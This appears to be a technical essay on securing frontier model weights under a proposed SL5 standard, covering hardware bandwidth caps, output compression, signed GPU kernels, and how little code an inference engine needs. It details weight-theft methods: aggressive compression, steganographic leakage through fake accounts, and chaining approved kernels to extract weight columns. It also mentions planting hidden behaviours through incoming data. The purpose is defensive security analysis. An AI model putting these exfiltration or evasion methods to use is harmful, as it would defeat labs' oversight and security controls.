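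An enclave may contain only the minimum necessary software. Engineers have to test and sign each program first, which conflicts with compilers that generate code during a run. Researchers can't open an interactive coding session in an enclave. They have more freedom in the surrounding network. The standard was written with automated AI research in mind, so it lets AI models there run code that no human has fully reviewed.

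Thiergart and colleagues also want small code, and a lab with a 25,000-line training stack would find their rules much easier to follow. But they set no maximum number of lines, and they don't rely on the approved code being free of flaws.

### A limit on outgoing data

*Prevent Exfiltration*, the standard's control on data leaving an enclave, requires hardware that limits how many bits can go out per second. An intruder who controls every machine inside can choose what to send but can't exceed that limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, whatever the attack.

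A bandwidth limit works only if the intruder can't change it. An ordinary network switch can restrict traffic, but it runs a large operating system and usually accepts new settings over the network. A link that physically can't exceed the limit doesn't have this weakness. To prevent theft over the network, the defender can then trust one simple device instead of millions of lines of code. The lab also has to close every other way out, so the standard bans wireless equipment and requires shielding against the radio signals that computers give off.

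If the weights take up S bytes and the link carries R bits per second, copying them takes 8S/R seconds. At a cap of 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), copying 500 GB takes four million seconds (4 × 10¹² / 10⁶), or about 46 days. Raising the cap to 10 Mb/s cuts the time to less than five days.

A thief can also compress the weights before copying them. Labs already use quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, but they need the compressed model to run well immediately. A thief can accept a greater loss of performance and repair it with extra training after the theft. The table gives the time needed to copy a model with a trillion weights, which takes up 500 GB at four bits per weight.

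| Bits per weight | Size | At 0.1 Mb/s | At 1 Mb/s | At 10 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 5 years | 185 days | 19 days |
| 4 | 500 GB | 463 days | 46 days | 4.6 days |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 133 days | 13 days | 32 hours |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |

The last two rows come from Brown, Rivera and colleagues' *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight by replacing small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a codebook. Then they retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A seven-billion-weight model dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, but it got only a twentieth as much retraining.

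The 0.1-bit row is speculative. Brown and colleagues found that the weights of Llama-3-70B could be compressed that far with little numerical error, but they didn't test how well the compressed model worked. Still, a lab should probably plan for a thief who can compress the weights to about 1.15 bits each. To make that thief wait 46 days, the lab would have to lower the cap to about 0.3 Mb/s.

Even 46 days isn't long for an operation that can spend years on one target. A 1 Mb/s link can carry nearly 4 TB in a year, so unless the lab sets the cap extremely low, it only gives somebody more time to notice. Thiergart and colleagues ask for monitoring as well, and leave the exact limit to each lab.

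Avoiding detection slows the thief down further. Using the whole link would block legitimate traffic and be noticed quickly. If the lab inspects what leaves, the thief also has to hide the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. Brown and colleagues model an attacker with 200,000 fake accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, who can hide stolen data in a tenth of the text's bits. By their formula, stealing a model with 1.8 trillion weights takes about 188 days at half a bit per weight, and more than 16 years at 16 bits. If each account also receives one image a day, the theft at half a bit per weight takes less than four days.

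Anthropic has had a preliminary version of such controls since May 2025. Its systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. This is weaker than a fixed cap because it depends on the detection software continuing to work. The company aims to make the limits low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very hard even for an attacker who had significantly compromised its systems.

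### How much has to leave

Under the standard, the cap applies only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Otherwise, the lab needs other controls.

A popular chatbot does not meet this condition. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about the work by Rinberg and colleagues, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. A cap on outgoing data just high enough to serve customers would therefore allow someone to send out the whole model in about a day.

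The problem exists even for a single rack. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a rack of 72 GPUs serving a 671-billion-weight model sends out about 1.4 megabytes of text per second, or more than 11 Mb/s. A link of that speed could carry 500 GB in four days. A link fast enough for a hundred such racks could carry the weights out in about an hour.

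Compressing the outputs would allow a lower cap. If the enclave and a computer outside it run the same small language model, both can predict most of each answer, and the enclave only has to send corrections. Rinberg and colleagues compressed chat text to about a tenth of its size this way, using small models adapted to different topics. At that ratio the rack needs only about 1.2 Mb/s, and sending out 500 GB would again take more than a month. However, both computers have to calculate exactly the same predictions. GPUs often produce slightly different numbers, and one mismatch can ruin the rest of a message.

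A more dramatic method sends only ten bits per problem. A small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its own answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, this fixed 7.9% of the problems that the small model got wrong and the large one got right. The small model fixed 6.5% when it answered the questions itself, so the ten bits added little, even though the large model could see the correct answers. A service like this would be hard to sell to customers who are used to the large model.

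*Prevent Exfiltration* suggests simpler ways to send less data out of the enclave, such as removing a model's private reasoning before its answer leaves. A lab can also put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. This is easier for internal research than for public serving, because the lab controls both the model and the systems that use it.

Training within one enclave makes little use of the capped link, since the chips exchange data inside the barrier. But each enclave must fit in one facility, and the standard forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that their example model produces about 1.3 TB of gradients per training step. Sending them over a 1 Mb/s link would take 124 days, whereas a step normally takes around ten seconds. A lab that wanted to train across several sites would have to move the data on encrypted drives, and Thiergart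 and colleagues acknowledge that this could rule out multi-site training.

### Approved operations in the wrong order

The standard is also meant to stop a compromised host computer from getting the weights out of the GPU. The chip must keep the host out of its memory and check the signature on every GPU kernel. These measures aren't enough, because an attacker can combine individually harmless kernels to leak data.

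Suppose one signed kernel multiplies a table of weights W by an input x, and another copies results back to the host. An intruder sends an input with a one in the first position and zeros everywhere else. The result is the first column of W, which the second kernel copies to the host. By repeating this with the one in each position, the intruder can get the whole table while both kernels behave as their reviewers approved.

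Thiergart and colleagues propose two ways to prevent this. With attested task sequences, the chip's firmware lets operations run only in an approved order, so the host can't request a copy halfway through a forward pass. The other way is to allow only fused kernels that engineers have checked can't leak data, either individually or in combination. If one kernel did the entire forward pass, the host would send in tokens and get back only the next token.

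Serving suits both techniques best because it repeats the same operations. The approved sequence for training would have to include the step that saves the weights, and researchers change the sequence whenever they try a new method. Interpretability researchers often want to read the intermediate values that a fused kernel hides. *Open Questions*, the standard's list of unsolved problems, includes whether either technique is feasible for training and these other kinds of work, or even for inference, and whether suitable chips will be available in time.

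### Objections

Upload limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, as Ryan Greenblatt conceded in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), an early public case for the idea. He saw about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to get past a data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that they would be useful without such a strong guarantee. To guard the building, the standard calls for interlocking doors and at least two cleared people present at all times. But it also has large transfers leave on encrypted drives. A thief who copies one of those drives then needs only the key, and upload limits don't protect it, because a 256-bit key crosses a 1 Mb/s link in a fraction of a millisecond. The lab therefore has to protect the keys separately, and the standard requires chips to store them where the host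 can't read them.

Insiders are harder to deal with, because they may be able to approve bad code or replace the device that enforces the cap. The standard requires two people to authorize sensitive operations, which stops an insider acting alone but not two working together. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private companies have limited ability to vet their staff, and that labs may need the government's help.

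The cap also does not prevent sabotage. An attacker who wants to plant a hidden behaviour in a model needs to get data in, and a small amount may be enough. The standard requires labs to hold incoming data in a separate area, screen it automatically and have people review what the screening flags. According to the standard, however, the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The size of the training code matters for sabotage because a flaw that lets someone alter the weights is dangerous even if no weights leave.

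Research ideas are too small for the cap to protect. A 60-kilobyte description of a new training method would cross the 1 Mb/s link in half a second. The network's lack of outside connections gives some protection, but an employee can remember the idea and share it outside.

Finally, all this could make researchers much less productive. The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the standard, wants labs to prepare now but take on most of the burden only if they need to. Its goal, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, is for labs to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The leading labs are far from SL5. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarizes a Financial Times report from December in which two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below Level 3.

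In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run typical workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, but its update doesn't include a figure for the loss. It had also put little work into matching physical security. Anthropic now plans to move inference systems into isolated environments soon, but it hasn't announced a plan to do this for training.

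## How much code a forward pass needs

The forward pass, the core of the inference systems that Anthropic plans to isolate, can be a very short program. Karpathy showed this in July 2023 with llama2.c, which runs Meta's Llama 2 models from a single C file, run.c. The file uses only the C standard library and its maths functions, so it implements all the arithmetic that nanochat uses PyTorch for.

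People give different sizes for run.c because it grew. An early copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, has roughly 500 lines, or about 430 without blank ones. Karpathy's README describes a 700-line file, but the later version in Hugging Face's *Upload 32 files* has 973 lines. The early copy couldn't accept a prompt, and most of the added code handles prompts, chat and ways of choosing the next token, while the forward pass hardly grew. The project last changed in August 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*.

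The 973 lines, including comments and blank lines, divide up like this:

| Part of run.c | Lines |
|---|---|
| Data structures and working memory | 110 |
| Loading the weights | 68 |
| Forward pass | 185 |
| Tokenizer | 209 |
| Choosing the next token | 143 |
| Generation loop, timer and keyboard input | 80 |
| Chat mode | 91 |
| Command-line options | 87 |

### From a file of weights to a list of scores

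The weight file starts with seven numbers that describe the model, such as how many layers it has. The weights follow in a fixed order. run.c maps the file into memory instead of copying the weights there. The file's contents appear at a range of memory addresses, and the operating system reads each part from disk when the program first uses it. About 50 lines do this, and most of them work out where each table of weights begins. When llama.cpp, a much larger program for running models on ordinary computers, switched to this method in 2023, it loaded Meta's first LLaMA 100 times faster and used half the memory, according to Justine (2023). A lab that encrypts its weight files would lose some of this benefit, because it would have to decrypt the weights into memory first.

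Daslang's *dasLLAMA-00*, a programming tutorial, lists five small functions that do all the maths in a program like this. They are matrix multiplication, normalization, softmax, the activation function silu, and rotary position encoding.

The forward pass in run.c handles one token at a time. It starts by looking up the token's row in a table of weights, which gives a list x of 4,096 numbers in the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Each layer calculates changes to x and adds them on. Before each calculation, the program rescales x to keep its numbers in a manageable range:

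o_j = w_j x_j / √(mean of x² + 0.00001)

The w_j are learned weights, and the small constant prevents division by zero. This function takes 14 lines. Matrix multiplication takes 13, and Karpathy notes in a comment that the program spends by far the most time there.

The first half of a layer is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Three matrix multiplications turn x into a query q, a key k and a value v. The program compares the current token's query with the key of every token t so far, and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values:

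s_t = q · k_t / √d

a_t = e^(s_t) / Σ_u e^(s_u)

output = Σ_t a_t v_t

Here d is the length of the query. The middle formula is softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, for example, get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Run.c does this separately for several slices of the query, called heads. Attention takes 39 lines, plus 19 for softmax.

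These formulas ignore the order of the tokens. Rotary position encoding fixes this by grouping the numbers in q and k into pairs and rotating each pair (a, b) by an angle θ:

(a, b) → (a cos θ − b sin θ, a sin θ + b cos θ)

θ = position × 10,000^(−i/d)

The index i starts at 0 and rises by 2 with each pair, so later pairs turn more slowly. Rotating two pairs by the same extra angle doesn't change their dot product, so the score s_t depends on how far apart two tokens are, wherever they appear in the text. The rotation takes 16 lines of code.

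The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so run.c stores them in two arrays, called the KV cache, rather than recalculating them for every new token. In the 7-billion-weight model, the cache takes 2 × 32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 4 bytes, or about 1 MB, per token. A full context of 4,096 tokens needs more than 4 GB.

The second half of a layer is the feed-forward step, which works on each token separately:

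output = W₂(silu(W₁x) × W₃x)

silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The multiplication sign means entry-by-entry multiplication. This step takes 25 lines. After the last layer, the program normalizes x once more and multiplies it by a final table to get a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

Next, run.c chooses a token in one of three ways. It can take the token with the highest score, or convert the scores to probabilities with softmax and draw at random. The default is top-p sampling, which sorts the tokens by probability and draws only from the most likely ones, keeping just enough of them for their total probability to pass 0.9. The user can set a temperature, and run.c divides the scores by it before softmax, so a lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely.

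This is enough to run a real model, but slowly. Karpathy got about four tokens per second from the 7-billion-weight model on a cloud machine using 96 processor threads, and about one token every 30 seconds on a MacBook Air.

### Handling text takes more code than the arithmetic

The tokenizer takes more code than the forward pass. It splits the prompt into characters, looks each one up in the vocabulary, and then repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair with the best score until no pair can merge. The code also has to handle characters that take up several bytes, characters missing from the vocabulary, and the quirks of the tokenizer Meta used. Karpathy wrote of one step that he was "pretty sure this isn't correct in the general case".

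This is also where an attacker would look first. Karpathy warns in the comments that the chat code "is not safely implemented". If the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) comes from the command line, the program copies it into a 512-byte space without checking its length. A longer prompt overwrites adjacent memory, which is a well-known way to take over a C program. The loader also doesn't check that the weight file is as long as its first seven numbers imply, but this is less of a risk because a lab controls its own weight files.

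Another machine could turn text into tokens and back. The machine with the weights would then need only the first three parts in the table, the code for choosing a token and a short loop, which total just over 500 lines. Moving the choice of token to the other machine too would save 143 lines, but the machine with the weights would then have to send out all 32,000 scores for every token. At four bytes per score, that is 128 KB instead of a two-byte token number, which makes it a poor choice for a lab that limits outgoing data.

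Meta's models come in a different file format, so llama2.c also includes a 567-line Python script that reads every weight and writes the file run.c expects. The script uses PyTorch, so PyTorch is part of the trusted code base wherever the script runs, even if a lab runs it only once, before the weights reach the serving machines.

### More weights don't need more code

The same 973 lines of code run both a story-writing model with 260,000 weights and the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion, more than 25,000 times as many. For the larger model, the seven numbers at the start of the model file change and the loops run longer.

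Model size did cause one bug in early versions. They calculated positions in the weight file with 32-bit integers, which can't exceed about 2.1 billion, so they failed on the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. One set of tables in that model has 40 × 5,120 × 13,824 entries, or 2.8 billion, while the equivalent set in the 7-billion-weight model has 32 × 4,096 × 11,008, or 1.4 billion. The later code avoids the problem by storing the number of layers and the current layer as 64-bit integers.

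Programmers have also competed to make such programs as small as possible. rdmsr's *sectorllm* is 1,356 bytes of machine code that a PC can boot from disk without an operating system. It runs a model with 260,000 weights and five layers, always picks the most likely token, and has a fixed prompt. A Python script rounds the weights to eight bits beforehand and calculates tables of exponentials so that the main program doesn't have to. A larger model would need a different processor mode to access enough memory.

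Cable's *ChatIOCCC* (2024), which won a prize in a contest for deliberately unreadable C, runs the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 with 1,750 bytes of source code. Source text and machine code aren't directly comparable, but both programs would fit on a page. They differ more in their data, since Cable's program needs about 11 GB of memory.

Carlini's *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2* (2023) describes a similar program for an older OpenAI model and gives the size of each part. About 1,900 bytes of code do the arithmetic, including 600 that describe the model's architecture. About 1,200 more load files and handle text.

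Programs like these are not secure. Carlini's tokenizer replaces a fast method with one that needs less code but can take exponentially longer on some inputs. The program also reads up to 999 characters into a 1,000-byte buffer that already holds eight, so a long enough line writes past the end. Carlini wrote it for fun, and neither choice matters on a hobbyist's laptop. But a reviewer would find run.c much easier to check than Carlini's program or Cable's, even though it is many times longer.

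### New architectures and faster chips do

Some architectural changes need very little extra code. Larger Llama 2 models let several query heads share one set of keys and values, which makes the KV cache smaller. According to *llama2.c*, a page of notes on Karpathy's project, the 70-billion-weight model has 64 query heads but only eight key-value heads, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. Run.c supports this by calculating one ratio and using it to find the right key and value. Quantization needs more code. A second version of the program, runq.c, stores each weight as an eight-bit integer and gives each group of weights a shared scale factor. It has 1,092 lines, 119 more than run.c.

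Mixture of experts takes a moderate amount of code if speed doesn't matter. In each layer, a small table of weights scores the feed-forward blocks, called experts, for each token, and the program adds up the outputs of the best few:

output = Σ_e g_e FFN_e(x)

The sum covers the chosen experts, and g_e is the softmax of their scores. A plain loop for this would add perhaps 30 lines to run.c. According to lecture notes from Oakland University, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers with 128 experts each and uses four of them per token in each layer. Each expert has three tables of 2,880 × 2,880 weights, so the experts hold nearly 115 billion weights, but a token uses only about 3.6 billion of them, which greatly reduces the arithmetic.

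Doing this quickly on a GPU is much harder, because different tokens in a batch need different experts. naklecha's *SimpleLLM* is an engine for this one model on a single NVIDIA H100. It is advertised as about 950 lines, and the files it lists add up to 979: 563 for the engine, 324 for the model and 92 for the tokenizer. The list leaves out a folder of GPU kernels, some copied or adapted from larger projects. The folder includes separate kernels for choosing experts, sending tokens to them, packing the tokens together and multiplying by four-bit weights. The engine also needs Python, a compiler for those kernels, and FlashAttention 2, a library of attention kernels that runs on top of PyTorch. By the counting rules used for tinygrad, the 979 lines are the project's own code and only a small part of the software that can read the weights.

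The engine is fast, though. It generated 135 tokens per second for one request, compared with 138 for vLLM, a widely used serving engine. With 64 requests at once, it generated 4,041 tokens per second, compared with vLLM's 3,846. Batching, or serving many requests together, raised its total output thirtyfold because the GPU can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for several requests. An engine can therefore be short and competitive if it serves one model on one chip and relies on other people's kernels. Other small engines, such as nano-vLLM and Mini-SGLang, make similar compromises.

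Llama.cpp, by contrast, has its own library of operations, ggml, and supports many families of models on many kinds of chip. ggml-org's *Inference of Meta's LLaMA model (and others) in pure C/C++* also lists image input, tool calls and plugins for text editors, and ggml-org has since added the ability to run models in a web browser. Together, llama.cpp and ggml certainly come to more than 100,000 lines, though that is a rough estimate. Both run.c and llama.cpp can run Llama 2, so nearly all of the difference in size comes from speed and generality.

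### A self-contained engine for 284 billion weights

The best evidence that a small engine can run a large modern model is antirez's *ds4.c*, released in May 2026. Antirez, who created the database Redis, wrote it for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights and which he considers "quasi-frontier". Unlike simple-llm, ds4 doesn't depend on PyTorch or any other AI library. It does contain some code from ggml, including GPU kernels and the tables for its number formats, and antirez says the project would not exist without llama.cpp.

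Antirez doesn't give a line count. The program is certainly much longer than run.c, because it includes GPU kernels, a web server and code for saving conversations to disk. At first it ran only on Apple's GPUs. The later version in antirez's *DwarfStar 4* also runs on NVIDIA's, and volunteers maintain a separate version for AMD's.

At 16 bits per weight, the model would take up 568 GB. Most of the weights are in the experts that the model chooses from for each token. Antirez stores these experts at about two bits per weight and the rest of the model at higher precision. The file is 81 GB, an average of 2.3 bits per weight, and fits in the memory of a 128 GB laptop. He reports that the compressed model works reliably with coding agents. A version with four-bit experts needs a bigger machine but runs at nearly the same speed.

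The table gives speeds with long prompts, in tokens per second. Each comes from a single run.

| Machine | Bits per expert weight | Prompt length | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro M3 Max | 2 | 11,709 | 250 | 21 |
| Mac Studio M3 Ultra | 2 | 11,709 | 468 | 27 |
| Mac Studio M3 Ultra | 4 | 12,018 | 449 | 27 |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 2 | 7,047 | 344 | 14 |

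DeepSeek's attention needs much more bookkeeping than Llama's. For Llama, run.c keeps a full key and value for every token, while DeepSeek V4 Flash keeps full entries only for a window of recent tokens and compresses older ones. In some layers, a small scoring step called an indexer selects which compressed entries to read. Ds4 may therefore have to store five things for a layer: the recent entries, the compressed entries, the compressor's unfinished work, and the indexer's own compressed entries and unfinished work. This design uses less memory. A million tokens take about 26 GB, or 26 KB each, while Llama 2 needs about 1 MB per token in run.c, even though it has a fortieth as many weights. Part of that difference comes from run.c's use of 32-bit numbers.

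These speeds are fast enough for one person, but ds4 doesn't batch requests, so it answers them one at a time. If ten people ask the MacBook for a 500-token answer to a long prompt at the same time, each answer takes 23 seconds to generate, and the last person waits about three and a half minutes for theirs to begin, not counting the time spent processing prompts. That wait might be acceptable at a small government site of the kind RAND proposes, but it wouldn't be for a commercial chatbot.

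The programs leave out different things:

| Program | Batching | GPU support | Models | Several devices | Input from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sectorllm | No | No | One tiny Llama 2 model | No | None, as the prompt is fixed |
| Carlini's program | No | No | GPT-2 | No | A long line overruns memory |
| llama2.c | No | No | Llama 2 family | No | A long system prompt overruns memory |
| simple-llm | Yes | NVIDIA H100 | gpt-oss-120b | No | No web server |
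| ds4 | No | Apple and NVIDIA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | Web server in the same program as the model |

The last entry is a problem for anyone who wants to use ds4 to protect weights, because the threads that read web requests run in the same process as the model. This is also the part that has grown, with features that a forward pass doesn't need. The later version accepts another request format, records every tool call so that it can reproduce the exact text, and comes with its own coding agent.

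Ds4 also needs a GPU driver and an operating system. Antirez warned that its slower, processor-only mode would crash macOS because of a bug in Apple's memory management that nobody could have found by reviewing ds4.

The short time it took to build ds4 may be the most encouraging fact for a defender. Antirez built it in a week with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working 14 hours a day on average, and doubts that anyone could have done it that fast without such help. If about 100 hours of an expert's time is enough to write an engine for one model, a lab can feasibly write a new one whenever its architecture changes, and needn't keep code for every model it has served. Reviewing each new engine could easily take longer than writing it. Antirez checks ds4 mainly by comparing its token probabilities with those from DeepSeek's own service, which catches arithmetic mistakes but not a web server that mishandles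 a hostile request.

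## What production serving engines add, and how much of it is optional

Answering one request at a time, as ds4 does, leaves most of a GPU's computing power unused, because the GPU can do arithmetic much faster than it can read weights from memory. Production engines such as vLLM and SGLang therefore depend on batching requests, but most of their code does other things.

### Why a large service has to batch

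Suppose a layer multiplies M tokens by an N × K table of 16-bit weights. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), it does 2MNK operations and reads 2NK bytes of weights, which works out at M operations per byte. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives the peak speeds of NVIDIA's H100 NVL as 835 trillion operations and 3.9 trillion bytes per second:

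835 / 3.9 ≈ 214 operations per byte

With one user, M is 1, so the GPU uses less than half a percent of its arithmetic capacity. In theory, more users add almost no time until the batch reaches about 214 tokens.

A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at this precision. Reading it once takes 4.1 milliseconds, so a single user can get at most 244 tokens per second. A batch of 200 users gets 200 tokens in the same 4.1 milliseconds, or nearly 49,000 per second. If the GPU costs $3 an hour (an invented price), a million tokens cost $3.42 with one user and less than two cents with 200. A company that didn't batch would have to charge far more than its competitors.

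Real engines fall short of these limits, but the gain from batching is still large. In *Understanding LLM Inference Through Nano-vLLM*, dongwang218 (2026) ran 128 prompts through a 4-billion-weight model on an H100 and got 18,327 tokens per second while the model was generating output. A single user could get at most about 485 tokens per second from a model that size, even at the H100 NVL's memory speed, so batching gave nearly 40 times as many.

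Mixture-of-experts models need even bigger batches. In gpt-oss-120b, four of 128 experts are active per token, so each expert gets one token in 32 on average. The batch would need about 6,800 tokens to give each expert 214.

Batching doesn't let users share reads of the KV cache, because each user has a separate one. *PAPI* (2025) reports that larger batches did not change the number of operations per byte in attention. If 50 users of the 8-billion-weight model each have 1 GB of cache, the GPU has to read 50 GB of cache for every 16 GB of weights. Much of the other code in a serving engine manages this cache memory.

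### Filling the batch

Requests finish at different times. If nine requests in a fixed batch of ten need 100 tokens and one needs 1,000, nine places are empty for the last 900 steps, and only 19% of the batch's capacity is used. **Continuous batching** solves this by replacing finished requests with waiting ones before every step. In nano-vLLM, a small engine modelled on vLLM, the scheduler that does this takes about 85 lines.

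A **paged KV cache** makes room for more requests. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so the simple approach is to reserve space for the longest conversation allowed. In run.c, this takes about 4 GB for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, even if the conversation stops after 300 tokens. A paged cache divides the memory into blocks (256 tokens each in nano-vLLM) and assigns them to a conversation as it grows. The 300-token conversation then needs only two blocks, or about 0.5 GB, so eight times as many conversations of that length fit. A table records where each conversation's blocks are, and the attention kernel uses it to find their keys and values.

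When the blocks run out, nano-vLLM drops the cache of the request that most recently started generating and recalculates it later. Its block manager is about 153 lines, including the code for **prefix reuse**, which saves work when requests start with the same text. For example, if a company puts the same 10,000 tokens of instructions before every question, reusing their cache for a 200-token question avoids processing 98% of the prompt.

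To find reusable blocks, nano-vLLM hashes each full block together with the previous block's hash. It reuses a block only if the entire prompt up to the end of that block matches, because keys and values depend on all earlier tokens. Different users' requests may then read the same memory, so a matching error could give someone the wrong context.

### Making answers faster

Engines process the prompt in a phase called *prefill*, then generate the answer one token at a time in a phase called *decode*. Prefill processes many tokens at once, so it can use most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts decode for a single user at only one or two operations per byte of memory traffic.

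While the engine prefills a long prompt in one pass, other users get no new tokens. At the H100's peak speed, a 100,000-token prompt takes the 8-billion-weight model about 1.9 seconds, not counting attention. **Chunked prefill** splits the prompt into pieces, and the engine can process other users' tokens alongside each piece. A 2,000-token piece takes about 38 milliseconds. Chunking also reduces the engine's peak memory use.

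Some labs also run **prefill and decode on separate machines**, so that long prompts can't interrupt decoding and the lab can tune each group of machines for its task. Both groups then need a copy of the weights, and the engine has to send the KV cache between them over a network. This adds communication code that a defender has to secure on machines that hold the weights.

**Overlapped scheduling** has the CPU prepare the next batch while the GPU works on the current one. Faster GPUs benefit more from reducing CPU delays. With one request at a time, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured NVIDIA's slower L4 at 81% of its peak memory bandwidth but the H100 at 27%, because the CPU took too long to launch each kernel. Engines also reduce this delay by recording a series of kernel launches and replaying them with one command, which takes about 60 lines of code in nano-vLLM.

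**Speculative decoding** gets several tokens from one reading of the weights, even for a single user. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. If the large model accepts three guesses and adds a token of its own, the user gets four tokens from that pass. The benefit shrinks in large batches because the GPU has less spare arithmetic capacity. Guessing can take even less computation when editing code, because the edited file mostly repeats the original, whose text can serve as the guess. *VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 5.95-fold speedup on such edits when the user supplies the expected text.

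### Supporting every model and customer

General-purpose engines also have to support whatever models and hardware their users choose. Luu (2026) says in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* that vLLM supports more than 1,000 model architectures and 600 types of accelerator (GPUs and similar chips). A lab serving its own model on one kind of chip needs to support only one architecture and one accelerator.

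Image input adds code to open picture files, resize them and turn the pixels into numbers for the model. With tool calls, a model's output can trigger a web search or run a program, so the engine has to recognize these calls in the output and check their format. Monitoring code records speeds, queue lengths and errors. Many engines also support adapters, small sets of extra weights that customize a model for a particular customer.

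vLLM's developers have added audio and video input, a load balancer, an external service for storing KV caches and a web interface for managing servers. These all have users, but none of them changes how the basic forward pass works.

Luu doesn't give a line count for vLLM. Factory's *vLLM*, an automatically generated guide to the code, counts about 290 model implementations. If they average 500 lines each, they total about 145,000 lines, not counting the engine, the web servers or vLLM's own library of GPU kernels. As a rough estimate, vLLM probably has several hundred thousand lines in all.

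The pace of change may be a bigger problem for a reviewer. In June 2026, vLLM's developers merged 1,918 sets of changes, an average of 64 a day, and they aim to release a new version every two weeks. At that rate, a team that took two weeks to review one version would then have about 900 more changes to review. The project has 266 automated test jobs, but Luu acknowledges that its developers can't yet say whether these cover all of the code.

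### A sixtieth of the code at similar speed

SGLang's developers have come closest to a controlled test of whether all this code is necessary. By December 2025, SGLang had grown to nearly 300,000 lines of Python. LMSYS's *Mini-SGLang* introduced a version with about 5,000 lines that includes continuous batching, prefix reuse, chunked prefill and overlapped scheduling.

LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, ran both engines with Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba, on four NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The GPUs split the model's calculations between them (tensor parallelism). Each engine handled the first 1,000 requests from a recording of real Qwen traffic. LMSYS reported that the two performed nearly identically in total output, the wait for the first token and the gaps between later tokens.

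The launch commands that SGLang's developers published with Mini-SGLang turned off prefix reuse in both engines. They also made SGLang decode with FlashInfer, a library of attention kernels that Mini-SGLang also uses. These settings make the comparison fairer, but they also mean that the test didn't measure how well either engine reuses prefixes. The test used one model of a type both engines support and required none of the features that only the full version has. The developers might also have been able to tune the full version further.

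The smaller count also leaves out the code that does most of the arithmetic. Mintlify's *Installation*, a guide to the smaller engine, lists its dependencies. Both engines use PyTorch, FlashInfer and sgl_kernel, SGLang's own library of GPU kernels. Mini-SGLang also imports Hugging Face's Transformers library, a web framework and the messaging library ZeroMQ, and it compiles some kernels at run time. The comparison is therefore good evidence that nearly 295,000 lines of Python made little difference to speed on this workload, but much weaker evidence about the size of the whole trusted code base.

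Nano-vLLM is smaller still, at about 1,200 lines. Ecosyste.ms' *Nano vLLM* (2025) reproduces a benchmark with Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, on a laptop's RTX 4070 GPU. Nano-vLLM and vLLM each processed 256 requests, with prompts and answers of 100 to 1,024 tokens. Nano-vLLM was about 5% faster, producing 1,434 tokens per second compared with vLLM's 1,362.

nano-vLLM can't serve the public in its current form. It takes a list of prompts and returns all the answers at the end. It has no web server and can't cancel a request or show an answer as the model writes it. It supports only Qwen3 models without experts, at 16 bits per weight, on a single machine. A tiny model on a laptop is also an easy test. When LMSYS ran nano-vLLM on an H200, Mini-SGLang was consistently faster, which LMSYS attributes to overlapped scheduling. Dongwang218's measurements fit this explanation, since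 nano-vLLM kept the H100 busy only about 80% of the time.

Kamahori and colleagues tested a much larger model. They had AI coding agents write a server from an empty repository for a single model, chip and type of traffic. For Qwen3.5-397B on four of AMD's MI300A chips, the agents first wrote a simple PyTorch program that produced 12.8 tokens per second. They then added prefix reuse, recorded kernel launches, a combined kernel for the experts and faster communication between the chips. The final server reached about 2,240 tokens per second, counting only requests that met the limits on waiting time. A version of SGLang that Kamahori and colleagues had adapted to the hardware and tuned reached 961.

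SGLang was at a disadvantage on these unusual chips. When the agents spent the same amount of time improving SGLang, their own server was only 1.37 times as fast as the improved version. On a more ordinary setup, an 8-billion-weight Llama model on an H100, their server roughly matched vLLM. These results are evidence that specializing doesn't make a server slower, though a specialized server isn't necessarily small. Kamahori and colleagues checked the answers against a reference program and had a separate agent look for cheating, such as stored answers to the test prompts, but neither check would reliably find a security flaw.

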